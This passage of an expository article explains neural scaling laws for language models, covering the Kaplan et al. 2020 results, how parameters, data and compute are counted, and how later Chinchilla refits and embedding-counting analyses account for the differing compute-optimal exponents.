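# Kaplan's 2020 scaling laws and what drives them: parameters, width, depth, data or compute

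## Loss, parameters, data and compute

Neural scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computation spent on training. The best-known ones for language models come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), a team largely at OpenAI. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that error falls smoothly, following a power law, as the number of parameters, the dataset or the compute grows, provided the other two are not in short supply. It also reported that whether a network of a given size is wide and shallow or narrow and deep hardly matters. Researchers have since disputed both findings, and part of the dispute is about what each side counts and what it means by a cause.

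### Test loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in the 2020 experiments). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

The score for a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a score of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one twentieth gives 3.0. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would score ln 50,257, about 10.8. The average score over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and the average over text that the model did not train on is the test loss, L.

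L cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. After "she poured herself a cup of", for example, both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable. When a model predicts from the previous n tokens, the lowest possible average loss is the conditional entropy of the next token given those n (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*). For a given n, this entropy depends only on the text, and it falls as n grows. The part of the loss that no model can remove is called the irreducible loss, E.

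### Counting parameters

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of m numbers. A stack of ℓ layers then updates the vector one layer at a time, and a last matrix converts the final vector into scores for the next token. The vector's length m is the model's width, and the number of layers ℓ is its depth. In each layer, attention brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

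Almost all the weights in a layer sit in a few matrices. Attention has four, each m by m: three produce the "queries", "keys" and "values" that settle how much each position takes from the others and what it takes, and the fourth maps the result back into the vector. That makes 4m² weights. The feed-forward network expands the vector from m numbers to 4m and shrinks it back, with two matrices of 4m² weights each, so 8m². A layer therefore has about 12m² weights, and the whole stack has

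N ≈ 12ℓm².

The formula ignores small terms such as biases, and its factor of 12 assumes the standard proportions. Many recent models use three feed-forward matrices instead of two, but their designers usually resize the layers to keep the total about constant, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the Google DeepMind guide How To Scale Your Model.

The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers of width 1,600, so N ≈ 12 × 48 × 1,600² ≈ 1.47 billion. Because this formula multiplies depth by the square of width, a network with a quarter of the layers and double the width, 12 layers of 3,200, has the same count. The two networks differ only in shape, with a width-to-depth ratio m/ℓ of about 33 for GPT-2 and 267 for the other.

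This N leaves out the embedding parameters, the weights that turn tokens and their positions into vectors. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them because the trends were cleaner without them. The GPT-2 shape, with a vocabulary of 50,257 and room for 1,024 positions, has 51,281 × 1,600, or 82 million, embedding parameters, which is under 6% of N. For a tiny model with two layers of width 128, N is about 393,000 and the embeddings come to 6.6 million, nearly seventeen times as many. Excluding embeddings therefore matters much more for the parameter counts of small models than for those of large ones. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind study that introduced the Chinchilla model, included the embeddings.

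### Counting data and operations

Dataset size, D, is the number of training tokens. Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) that training takes, and it follows from N and D. When a token passes through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes two derivatives for every matrix. One tells the training algorithm how to change the weights in that matrix. The other carries the error signal down to the layer below. Each costs as much as the forward multiplication did, so the backward pass adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over the whole of training

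C ≈ 6ND.

The 6ND approximation leaves out the computation attention uses to compare positions with one another. For a model with GPT-2's shape reading 1,024 tokens at a time, this adds about 5% to the forward pass. The addition grows with the length of the text, and How To Scale Your Model estimates that it exceeds all the other computation once the text is longer than roughly eight times the model's width, or about 12,800 tokens here. Hoffmann and colleagues compared a fuller count with 6ND for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, the rule fails unless N counts only the weights each token uses.

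Dataset size, D, often means the number of unique tokens, but compute depends on all the tokens processed, including repeats. The standard run in the 2020 experiments took 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens, or 131 billion tokens, from a training set of about 22 billion, so the model went over the data nearly six times. For a model with GPT-2's shape, such a run takes 6 × 1.47 billion × 131 billion, or about 1.2 × 10²¹, operations. Kaplan and colleagues avoided the ambiguity in D by writing C ≈ 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens per step and S is the number of steps. The product BS equals D only when training makes a single pass over the data.

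### Power laws and the irreducible loss

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For loss and parameter count it reads

L = (N_c/N)^α,

where N_c is a constant that sets the scale and α is the exponent. Taking logarithms gives ln L = α ln N_c − α ln N, which is a straight line of slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−α wherever one starts. With α = 0.076, the 2020 value for parameter count, that factor is 0.95: each doubling takes 5% off the loss.

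A power law like this approaches zero, but test loss cannot. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested. Later that year, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) also studied images, video and mathematics, and added a constant to the power law. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data, and the part that shrinks, the reducible loss, as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. They could not yet estimate the constant for language.

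With E added, the plot of L levels off towards E, and only L − E gives a straight line. The slope of the total loss at any point is −α(L − E)/L, so the apparent exponent is the true one multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. If E is 1.7, L is 2.0 and α is 0.34, the slope on the plot is about −0.05. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted published losses for Pythia, an openly released family of models, and found that leaving out E changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. They warn that the error can be larger. Exponents from fits with and without E are different quantities, so they can't be compared directly.

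### Two formulas for size and data together

The 2020 paper combined model size and data in what will be called here the Kaplan form:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D.

The formula's design follows three principles. First, changing the vocabulary should only rescale the loss. Second, the formula should reduce to the power law in N when data is unlimited, and to the power law in D when model size is unlimited. Third, for very large D, the remaining error should shrink in whole powers of 1/D, as expected from sampling noise. Kaplan and colleagues called the third principle speculative, and it is why N has an extra exponent inside the bracket and D does not.

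Hoffmann and colleagues used a plain sum, the Chinchilla form:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here E is the entropy of text. The N term is the extra loss that the best possible network with N parameters would have, and the D term is the further loss added by training on finite data for a finite number of steps.

Apart from the presence of E, the formulas differ in whether size and data interact. In the Chinchilla form, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. In the Kaplan form a small model gains less. With the constants that each team fitted, raising D from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss in the Kaplan form by 0.17 nats for a model of 100 million parameters and by 0.52 for one of 10 billion. The Chinchilla form gives 0.59 for both. (The two teams used different text and counted N differently, so the contrast to look at is the one within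 each formula.)

D also means different things in the two forms. In the Kaplan form, it is the amount of unique text, which the model may train on repeatedly until its test loss stops improving, so the D term measures overfitting. In the Chinchilla form, it is the number of tokens the model trains on in roughly one pass, so a small D also means a short training run.

### Three meanings of "drives"

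Saying that a quantity drives the loss can mean that it is the best single predictor of loss across a set of models, that increasing it lowers the loss while the other resources stay fixed, or that it appears in the correct explanation of where the error comes from. People use these meanings interchangeably, but an invented example shows how much they can differ.

Suppose the loss is the sum of an irreducible 1.7 nats, a term proportional to 1/m, where m is width, and a term proportional to 1/D^(1/3), where D is the number of training tokens. Depth has no effect. A laboratory that does not know this trains three models, doubling both width and depth each time and always using 20 tokens per parameter.

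| Depth ℓ | Width m | N (without embeddings) | D (unique tokens) | Width term | Data term | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 768 | 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.70 |
| 24 | 1,536 | 680 million | 13.6 billion | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| 48 | 3,072 | 5.4 billion | 109 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.95 |

Every eightfold increase in N halves the excess loss over 1.7, so parameter count predicts these losses perfectly. Anything else that increases in step with N, including D and C, predicts them equally well. But adding data lowers the loss much more than adding parameters does. Training the middle model on eight times the data lowers its loss by 0.20. Giving it eight times the parameters by doubling width and depth, with the data unchanged, requires the same increase in compute but lowers the loss by only 0.05. If all the new parameters go into depth, the loss does not change.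 In the explanation of the error, the model's share depends on width, not on N.

The laboratory could not discover any of this from its own three runs. Had the width and data terms both started at 0.50, the losses would have been identical. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, give the general version. If D = kN in every run and the two exponents are equal, the Chinchilla form collapses to

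L = (A + Bk^−α)/N^α + E,

and the coefficient on N silently absorbs the effect of data. They conclude that nobody can say what percentage of the reducible loss is due to size and what percentage to data unless the runs vary N and D independently.

Compute fits the second meaning awkwardly. In single-pass training C is 6ND, so nobody can raise compute while holding both N and D fixed. A claim that compute drives the loss has to be about prediction, or about the loss a budget can reach when divided well between model size and data.

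Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a fitted power law summarises a regime without identifying the mechanism behind it. Proposed mechanisms often involve quantities other than N. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, replace the N term of the Chinchilla form with one term for width and another for depth. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent for data from two measurements of the text: how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer.

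## What Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020

Researchers had found power laws for neural networks before 2020. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models for translation, language, images and speech on increasingly large subsets of their data, and looked for the best model size for each subset. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of dataset size. For word-level language models, the exponent was about 0.066, and the best model size grew roughly as the 0.7 power of dataset size.

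In 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues published *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, which predicts error from model size and data size in one formula. The core of the formula is the sum of a power law in model size, a power law in data size and an irreducible error. The Chinchilla formula of 2022 has the same structure. But Rosenfeld and colleagues' largest language model had 41 million parameters, and their largest text collection had 100 million words. Kaplan and colleagues went up to 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens, and treated training compute as a third variable.

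### The training runs

The text came from WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. OpenAI took the score as a rough sign that people had found the page worth reading. The collection has 20.3 million documents containing 22.9 billion tokens, and the team kept 660 million of those tokens for testing.

The models were transformers that read 1,024 tokens at a time. The smallest had 768 parameters without embeddings, which is what a single layer of width 8 contains, and the largest had 1.5 billion. Training sets ranged from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. Most runs lasted the standard 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, rose for the first 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. Large models became unstable at rates that small ones tolerated, so for most runs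 the team used a rule of thumb:

learning rate ≈ 0.003239 − 0.0001395 ln N.

This gives 0.00067 for 100 million parameters and 0.00035 for a billion. It reaches zero at about 12 billion, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that it fails above 10 billion.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that two runs differing only in their random seed ended about 0.02 nats apart, so they could not detect effects much smaller than that. When they trained models of different shapes at a fixed N, the loss varied by only a few percent. They also trained some LSTMs (an older type of network) and recurrent transformers for comparison. They then took models trained on WebText2 and tested them on books, Wikipedia and general web text. The loss there was somewhat higher, but it fell with nearly the same exponent as N grew, so the trend is not specific to the kind of text in WebText2.

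### Three laws in one variable

Kaplan and colleagues fitted one power law for each resource, and they measured each law under different conditions.

To measure the effect of parameter count, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on all of WebText2 until they were close to convergence, the point at which more training no longer lowers the loss. They left one-layer models out of the fit, as well as the very largest models, which had not converged. For data, they trained a single network with 36 layers of width 1,280 (708 million parameters without embeddings) on subsets of the text, and stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling. For compute, they used all their models' learning curves to find the lowest loss at each compute budget, then adjusted the budget to what it would have been with very small batches, a figure they called C_min.

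| Scarce resource | Fitted law | Conditions | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters N, without embeddings | L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076 | Near convergence, full dataset | 9,100 times |
| Unique tokens D | L = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095 | One large model, early stopping | 1,500 times |
| Compute C_min, in petaflop-days | L = (3.1 × 10⁸/C_min)^0.050 | Best model size, small batches, ample data | 1 million times |

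A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The exponent for compute was 0.057 without the batch-size adjustment.

For a model with 100 million parameters, the first law predicts a loss of (8.8 × 10¹³/10⁸)^0.076, or 2.83 nats. For a billion parameters, it predicts 2.38 nats, so increasing the parameters tenfold reduces the loss by 16%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,100, times as many parameters. Reducing it from 2.83 to 1.42 nats would therefore take a model with about 900 billion parameters, six hundred times larger than any in the study. The constant 8.8 × 10¹³ is the parameter count at which the formula gives a loss of exactly 1 nat, but its value depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning.

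Extrapolations this long are sensitive to the exponent. Later in 2020 Henighan and colleagues reported new language fits that used results from GPT-3, OpenAI's next and much larger series of models. The exponent for parameters came out at 0.070 and the one for compute at 0.048. With 0.070, halving the loss takes about 20,000 times the parameters instead of 9,100. (The largest GPT-3 models had not converged, which may account for some of the difference.)

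The laws also give conflicting predictions when applied outside their conditions. The data law predicts a loss of 2.10 nats for the full training set of 22 billion tokens. But Kaplan and colleagues measured that law with a 708-million-parameter network, for which the parameter law predicts 2.44 nats even with unlimited data. By these formulas, data limited this network more than its size did only below about 4.5 billion tokens. Predicting the loss when both parameters and data matter requires a formula that includes both.

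### Model size and data together

The Kaplan form is easiest to understand as one member of a family:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/k) + (D_c/D)^(α_D/k)]^k.

Any positive k satisfies the principles about vocabulary and about unlimited data or model size. Only the principle about sampling noise settles its value.

A model overfits because its training set is a random sample of text, with accidental patterns that the test text lacks. The variance of an average over D samples shrinks as 1/D, so if the loss responds smoothly to this sampling noise, the extra loss from finite data should also shrink as 1/D once D is very large. In the family above, D appears inside the bracket to the power α_D/k. This power must be 1 to match, so k has to equal α_D. With k = 1, the formula would be a plain sum, and its data term would fall as D^−0.095 however much data there was.

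Kaplan and colleagues trusted this argument least, because finite batches and imperfect optimisation also add noise, which could be larger. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that fractional powers of D are expected in some settings, and that later researchers did not adopt the formula.

To fit the formula, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on many subsets of the text. They used early stopping and 10% dropout, which switches off a random tenth of a network's units at each step to limit overfitting. The constants were close to those of the separate laws: α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. The fit was very good except on the smallest dataset, where a full pass over the text took only 40 steps. For the 708-million-parameter network, the formula gives a loss of 2.81 nats with a billion tokens, 2.42 with the full training set and 2.38 with unlimited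 data.

In this formula, the relative cost of finite data depends only on the ratio N^0.74/D, where 0.74 is α_N/α_D. Keeping the extra loss to about 2% requires

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74.

A model with a billion parameters needs 23 billion tokens to avoid noticeable overfitting, which is about the whole of WebText2. A model eight times larger needs only about five times the data. Hestness and colleagues had found instead that data has to grow faster than the model, roughly as N^1.4 if the best model size grows as D^0.7. But they asked a somewhat different question. They looked for the model that best fits a given dataset, while Kaplan and colleagues looked for the amount of data at which a given model stops overfitting noticeably.

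The interaction between size and data has lately found new support. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) kept the outer exponent k but left it free, and added an irreducible loss:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla form. Using a published grid of 404 runs, they estimated that larger models mostly gain more from extra data, which a plain sum cannot reproduce. In most of their tests, fitting k instead of fixing it at 1 cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. When Kricheli and colleagues refitted the original 2020 formula to new runs, it predicted losses away from the fitted runs worse than the Chinchilla form did, partly because some of the fits had failed. Kaplan and colleagues may have been right that size and data interact, but wrong about the exact exponents and in leaving out E.

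### Training steps and the critical batch size

The other two-variable law in the 2020 paper replaces dataset size with the number of training steps. A step on a large batch achieves more than a step on a small one, so Kaplan and colleagues put steps on a common scale. To do this, they used a theory that three of them had helped develop in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018).

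At each step, the training algorithm estimates the gradient, which tells it how to change the weights so that the loss falls fastest. The estimate is an average over the batch, so its variance shrinks in proportion to the batch size. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps needed. When the batch is large, the estimate is already accurate, and doubling the batch mostly wastes computation. The change comes roughly where noise and signal are equal, at a batch size of

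tr(Σ)/|G|²,

the summed variance of the gradients of single examples divided by the squared length of the true gradient. McCandlish and colleagues call this the gradient noise scale. On eight tasks, from image recognition to the video game Dota 2, it predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude.

The theory also gives the exchange rate between steps and data. Let S be the number of steps and T the number of tokens a run needs to reach a certain loss, and let S_min and T_min be the smallest possible values of each. Then

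(S/S_min − 1)(T/T_min − 1) = 1.

The critical batch size, B_crit, is T_min/S_min. A run at this batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens, which is a reasonable compromise between saving time and saving compute.

Kaplan and colleagues measured B_crit for transformers of two sizes. It seemed to depend on the loss alone:

B_crit = 2 × 10⁸/L^(1/0.21) tokens.

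This gives a critical batch size of 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 and 1.1 million at a loss of 3. The standard batch of 524,288 tokens was therefore above the critical size early in training and below it once the loss fell below about 3.5. When a standard run reaches a loss of 3, it has taken about three times the minimum number of steps (S_min) and used 1.5 times the minimum compute (C_min). The team converted all its runs to S_min and C_min in this way.

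Later experiments suggest that B_crit depends on the amount of training data rather than on the loss. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that B_crit grows as a power of the number of training tokens, whatever the model size. It was related to the loss only among runs with the same model size or the same number of tokens per parameter. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) reports that B_crit grows as N^0.47 in compute-optimal runs, but in those runs the data grows with the model. According to Bergsma and colleagues, B_crit barely changed in that study when model size varied and the data stayed fixed. Kaplan and colleagues used only two model sizes, so they had little chance of separating the effect of the loss from that of the data already seen. The distinction affects how to divide compute as well as what batch size to choose, because the rule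 for dividing compute includes B_crit.

With steps on a common scale, the second law is

L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (2,100/S_min)^0.76,

where N_c is 6.5 × 10¹³ and data is plentiful. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it to every point on their learning curves after the first 3,000 steps, so most of the points come from the middle of a run. For a model with a billion parameters, the first term is 2.35 nats. The second adds 0.31 after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after 100,000. The terms simply add, as in the Chinchilla form, so the loss still to be gained from training longer is the same for a small model as for a large one.

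A large model therefore reaches any given loss in fewer steps. In the measurements, the biggest models needed almost a hundred times fewer tokens than the smallest model that could reach the same loss. But a bigger model uses more compute per token. The question is at what size this extra compute outweighs the saving in tokens.

### Dividing a compute budget

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed amount of compute and plenty of text. Compute is 6NBS, with the batch size B set to B_crit, so a model with more parameters N can be trained for fewer steps S. In the law in N and S, the larger N lowers the first term and the smaller S raises the second.

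At the best model size, a small change in N makes no difference to the loss. Raising N by 1% lowers the first term by 0.077% of its value. It also removes 1% of the steps, which raises the second term by 0.76% of its value. (B_crit depends on the loss, but at this point the loss is not changing, so B_crit stays put.) The gain and the cost cancel when

0.077 × (first term) = 0.76 × (second term).

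The second term is then 0.077/0.76, or about 10%, of the first. The first term is the loss the model would reach at convergence, so the laboratory should stop training when the loss is still about 10% above that level.

The 10% is the same at every budget, so both terms stay in proportion to the total loss. As the loss L falls, model size N therefore grows as L^(−1/0.077), the number of steps S as L^(−1/0.76) and batch size B as L^(−1/0.21), with exponents of about −13.0, −1.3 and −4.8. Multiplying the three quantities gives C ∝ L^−19.1, or L ∝ C^−0.052, close to the exponent of 0.050 that the team had measured directly. Model size accounts for 13.0/19.1 of the growth in compute, so N ∝ C^0.68. Batch size grows as C^0.25 and the number of steps as C^0.07.

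Kaplan and colleagues also found the best sizes without the formula, by checking which model had the lowest loss at each budget. This gave their best-known result:

N ∝ C^0.73,

with batch size growing as C^0.24 and steps as C^0.03. They put the predicted exponent for N at 0.71 and described the agreement as within a few percent. The rounded constants they published give 0.68, and over a billionfold increase in compute, the difference between 0.68 and 0.73 amounts to a factor of nearly three in model size.

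The measured rule is N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × C^0.73 and D = 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in a single pass, and C is compute in petaflop-days. For ten times the compute, the rule gives a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times the data. It gives about 15 tokens per parameter at 1 petaflop-day and only 0.6 at 1,000 petaflop-days, though no run in the study used close to that much compute.

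The rule differed from the common practice of training a smaller model almost to convergence. Stopping 10% above a model's converged loss, rather than 2%, reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger, 7.7 times fewer steps and 65% less compute.

Any model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. This makes the exponent hard to measure, since a small bias in the losses can move the apparent optimum a long way. Repeating the measurement does not help if each measurement has the same bias. Henighan and colleagues found exponents between 0.64 and 0.75 for images, video and mathematics as well as language, and took this as a sign of something universal, but they used much the same methods. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that the Chinchilla law itself gives an exponent close to 0.73 if one simulates small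 models and does not count their embedding parameters.

### The authors' doubts and a contradiction

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged several limitations. They had no theory for any of the scaling laws and wrote that without one it was hard to know where the laws could be trusted. None of the formulas includes an irreducible loss. They did not adjust dropout to the size of the dataset, and they had little confidence in the formula for B_crit outside the range they tested.

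Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the learning rate mainly for runs trained to convergence. Short runs may do better with a higher rate, which they did not try. Under the compute rule, training stops before convergence, so the rule depends on the short runs they had tuned least.

The laws contradict each other at large scale. Under the compute rule, data grows with compute as C^0.27, but avoiding overfitting requires data to grow with parameters as N^0.74, which is C^0.54. A laboratory that followed the compute rule would eventually have too little data for its model, even if it never used a token twice.

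The same conflict appears in the loss. Under the compute law, loss falls as C^−0.050. But the data law sets a floor, the lowest loss any model can reach with a given amount of text, and if data grows only as C^0.27, this floor falls more slowly, as roughly C^−0.03. The compute law therefore eventually predicts losses below the floor. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two curves cross at about 10⁴ petaflop-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and said that at least one of the laws had to fail by then.

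Kaplan and colleagues allowed for an error of a factor of ten in either direction in where the lines cross, and their own constants differ enough to move the crossing that far. The paper gives the data requirement once as 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27, which puts the crossing near 10⁴ petaflop-days, and once as 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26, which puts it near 10⁵.

Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing might mark the point at which a transformer has learned all the reliable information in text. In that case, 1.7 nats per token would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language. The crossing alone is weak evidence for this, because two straight lines with different slopes must cross somewhere, as Henighan and colleagues noted when they found the same conflict in image models.

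Henighan and colleagues proposed a more mundane explanation. A small model needs several passes over its data to learn what it can, while a larger model gets closer to that limit in a single pass. Part of the gain along the compute law would then come from training becoming more efficient as models grow, and this gain would end once one pass is enough. After that, the loss would follow the data law, and the best balance between model size and data would shift. They did not test the idea. If it is right, the exponent of 0.73 holds only while larger models still make training more efficient, and at larger compute budgets the amount of data has to grow faster than C^0.27.

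## Which parameters to count, and the disagreement with Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of N because doing so put models of different depths on the same loss curve, except those with a single layer or an extreme shape. They had trained models of many shapes to near convergence, from 2 layers of width 128 up to networks of over a billion parameters, some with only 6 layers and some with 207. When they plotted the losses against total parameters, including embeddings, models of different depths followed different curves, so depth seemed to matter a great deal.

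The smallest of these models, with two layers of width 128, shows why. Nearly all of its 7 million weights are embeddings, and only 0.39 million are in its layers. A network with 8 layers of width 112 has almost the same total but three times as many weights in its layers, 1.2 million. The 2020 law for N predicts a loss of 4.31 nats for the shallow network and 3.96 for the deep one. Both networks lie on the same curve when loss is plotted against N, but a plot against total weights makes it look as if depth alone had lowered the loss by 0.35 nats.

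Kaplan and colleagues inferred that the embedding matrix could be smaller without doing harm. But their models used that matrix at both the input and the output. At the input it is a lookup table, and reading a row takes almost no computation. At the output, the same matrix turns the final vector into 50,257 scores, which takes about 2 × 50,257 × m operations per token in a network of width m. For the network of width 128, that is 12.9 million operations, compared with 0.8 million for the weights in the layers. The 2020 measure of compute left out the output operations, and so excluded most of the computation needed to train the smallest models.

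### The Chinchilla result

By 2022, most of the largest language models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Hoffmann and colleagues asked whether this was a good use of compute. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the exponent a in N ∝ C^a.

One of the Chinchilla team's methods resembled Kaplan's. The team trained each model size four times, with learning-rate schedules that differed in length by up to a factor of 16, and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. This gave a = 0.50.

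For another estimate of a, the Chinchilla team fixed nine compute budgets, between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of different sizes on each. At a given budget, the final loss is lowest at an intermediate model size, because a smaller model lacks capacity and a larger one is trained on too little text. The best sizes at the nine budgets gave a = 0.49.

They also fitted the Chinchilla form to all the final losses. As with the 2020 law for size and steps, the best model size for a fixed budget is the one at which a small change in N shifts the two terms by equal and opposite amounts:

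α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Since D = C/6N, it follows that N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). The fitted constants gave a = 0.46.

All three estimates are far below the 2020 exponent of 0.73, so the gap between the model sizes the two rules recommend grows with the compute budget. Given 1,000 times more compute, a laboratory following the 2020 rule would build a model 155 times larger and train it on 6.5 times more data. Under the 2022 rule, it would increase both about 32 times.

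Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Under the 2020 rule, a model trained with this compute would have had about 800 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of text. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

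The comparison was not perfectly controlled, since Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser and a slightly different mix of data. It was also trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. But the team also compared the model sizes that the two rules give for 10²¹ operations, and the size from their own rule again had a clear advantage.

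### Refitting the 2022 data

The estimate of 0.46 turned out to be a fitting error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of about 240 runs from the colours of the points in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got

L = 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366 + 1.82,

which gives a = 0.51. At Gopher's budget, these constants recommend about 72 billion parameters, close to Chinchilla's actual size, where the original ones recommended 40 billion.

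The original confidence interval for a, 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the DeepMind team had fewer than 500. A member of the team later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. The published paper also rounded β from 0.285 to 0.28, which made the formula even worse.

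The exponent still depends on the details of the fit. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits 217 of the runs, all below 10²¹ operations, and reports an exponent of 0.57, or 0.56 if the fit uses the logarithm of the loss. Analyses of the same experiments have thus produced values from 0.46 to 0.57, all well below Kaplan's 0.73.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the disagreement. In all of Kaplan's standard runs, the learning rate fell slowly over 131 billion tokens. A loss measured after 10 billion tokens therefore came from a model whose learning rate was still high, and it was higher than if the run had been planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but they didn't show that it changes the exponent. They also pointed out that many of Kaplan's models had under 100 million parameters,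 while most of theirs had over 500 million.

### How leaving out embeddings changes the exponent

Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song argue in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that the way of counting explains most of the gap. They start with how the two counts are related. If every model has the same ratio R of width to depth, then N = 12ℓm² = 12m³/R, so width grows as the cube root of N. Embeddings grow in proportion to width, and so

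N_total = N + ωN^(1/3),

where ω depends on the vocabulary and the ratio R. For the models in the Chinchilla study, which had a vocabulary of 32,000, ω is about 47,500. The embeddings then equal the layers at N = ω^1.5, or about 10 million parameters. At a billion they add less than 5%.

Pearce and Song put N_total into the Chinchilla form and worked out which N is best when compute is 6ND with embeddings left out, as in 2020. For very small models, N_total is nearly ωN^(1/3), so the size term shrinks only as N^(−α/3). Replacing α with α/3 in β/(α+β) gives an exponent of 0.76 with the refitted constants. For very large models the embeddings hardly count, and the exponent is 0.51. In between it first rises. As the layers take over from the embeddings, each doubling of N adds proportionally more to the total than the last, which favours larger models. Their formula gives these values:

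| Best N at a given budget, without embeddings | Local exponent a |
|---|---|
| Very small | 0.76 |
| 2 million | 0.98 |
| 10 million | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 |
| Very large | 0.51 |

No single power law describes this, but Pearce and Song fitted one to 20 simulated models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, roughly the range Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020. The exponent was 0.78, or 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants. The same simulation roughly reproduces the 2020 law for compute and loss. With E left out of the fit, as in 2020, the simulated loss falls as C^−0.066 to C^−0.069, compared with the C^−0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues reported.

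Pearce and Song then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total. They found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Both analyses used the same runs and losses, so the difference can only come from the counting. Still, five models within a factor of six in size are a narrow basis for estimating an exponent, and the close match to 0.50 and 0.73 is probably partly luck.

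### Warmup and tuning

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested the discrepancy more directly in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They imitated the 2020 set-up with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. They started from an exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues measured before adjusting for batch size. The adjustment lowered it to 0.73.

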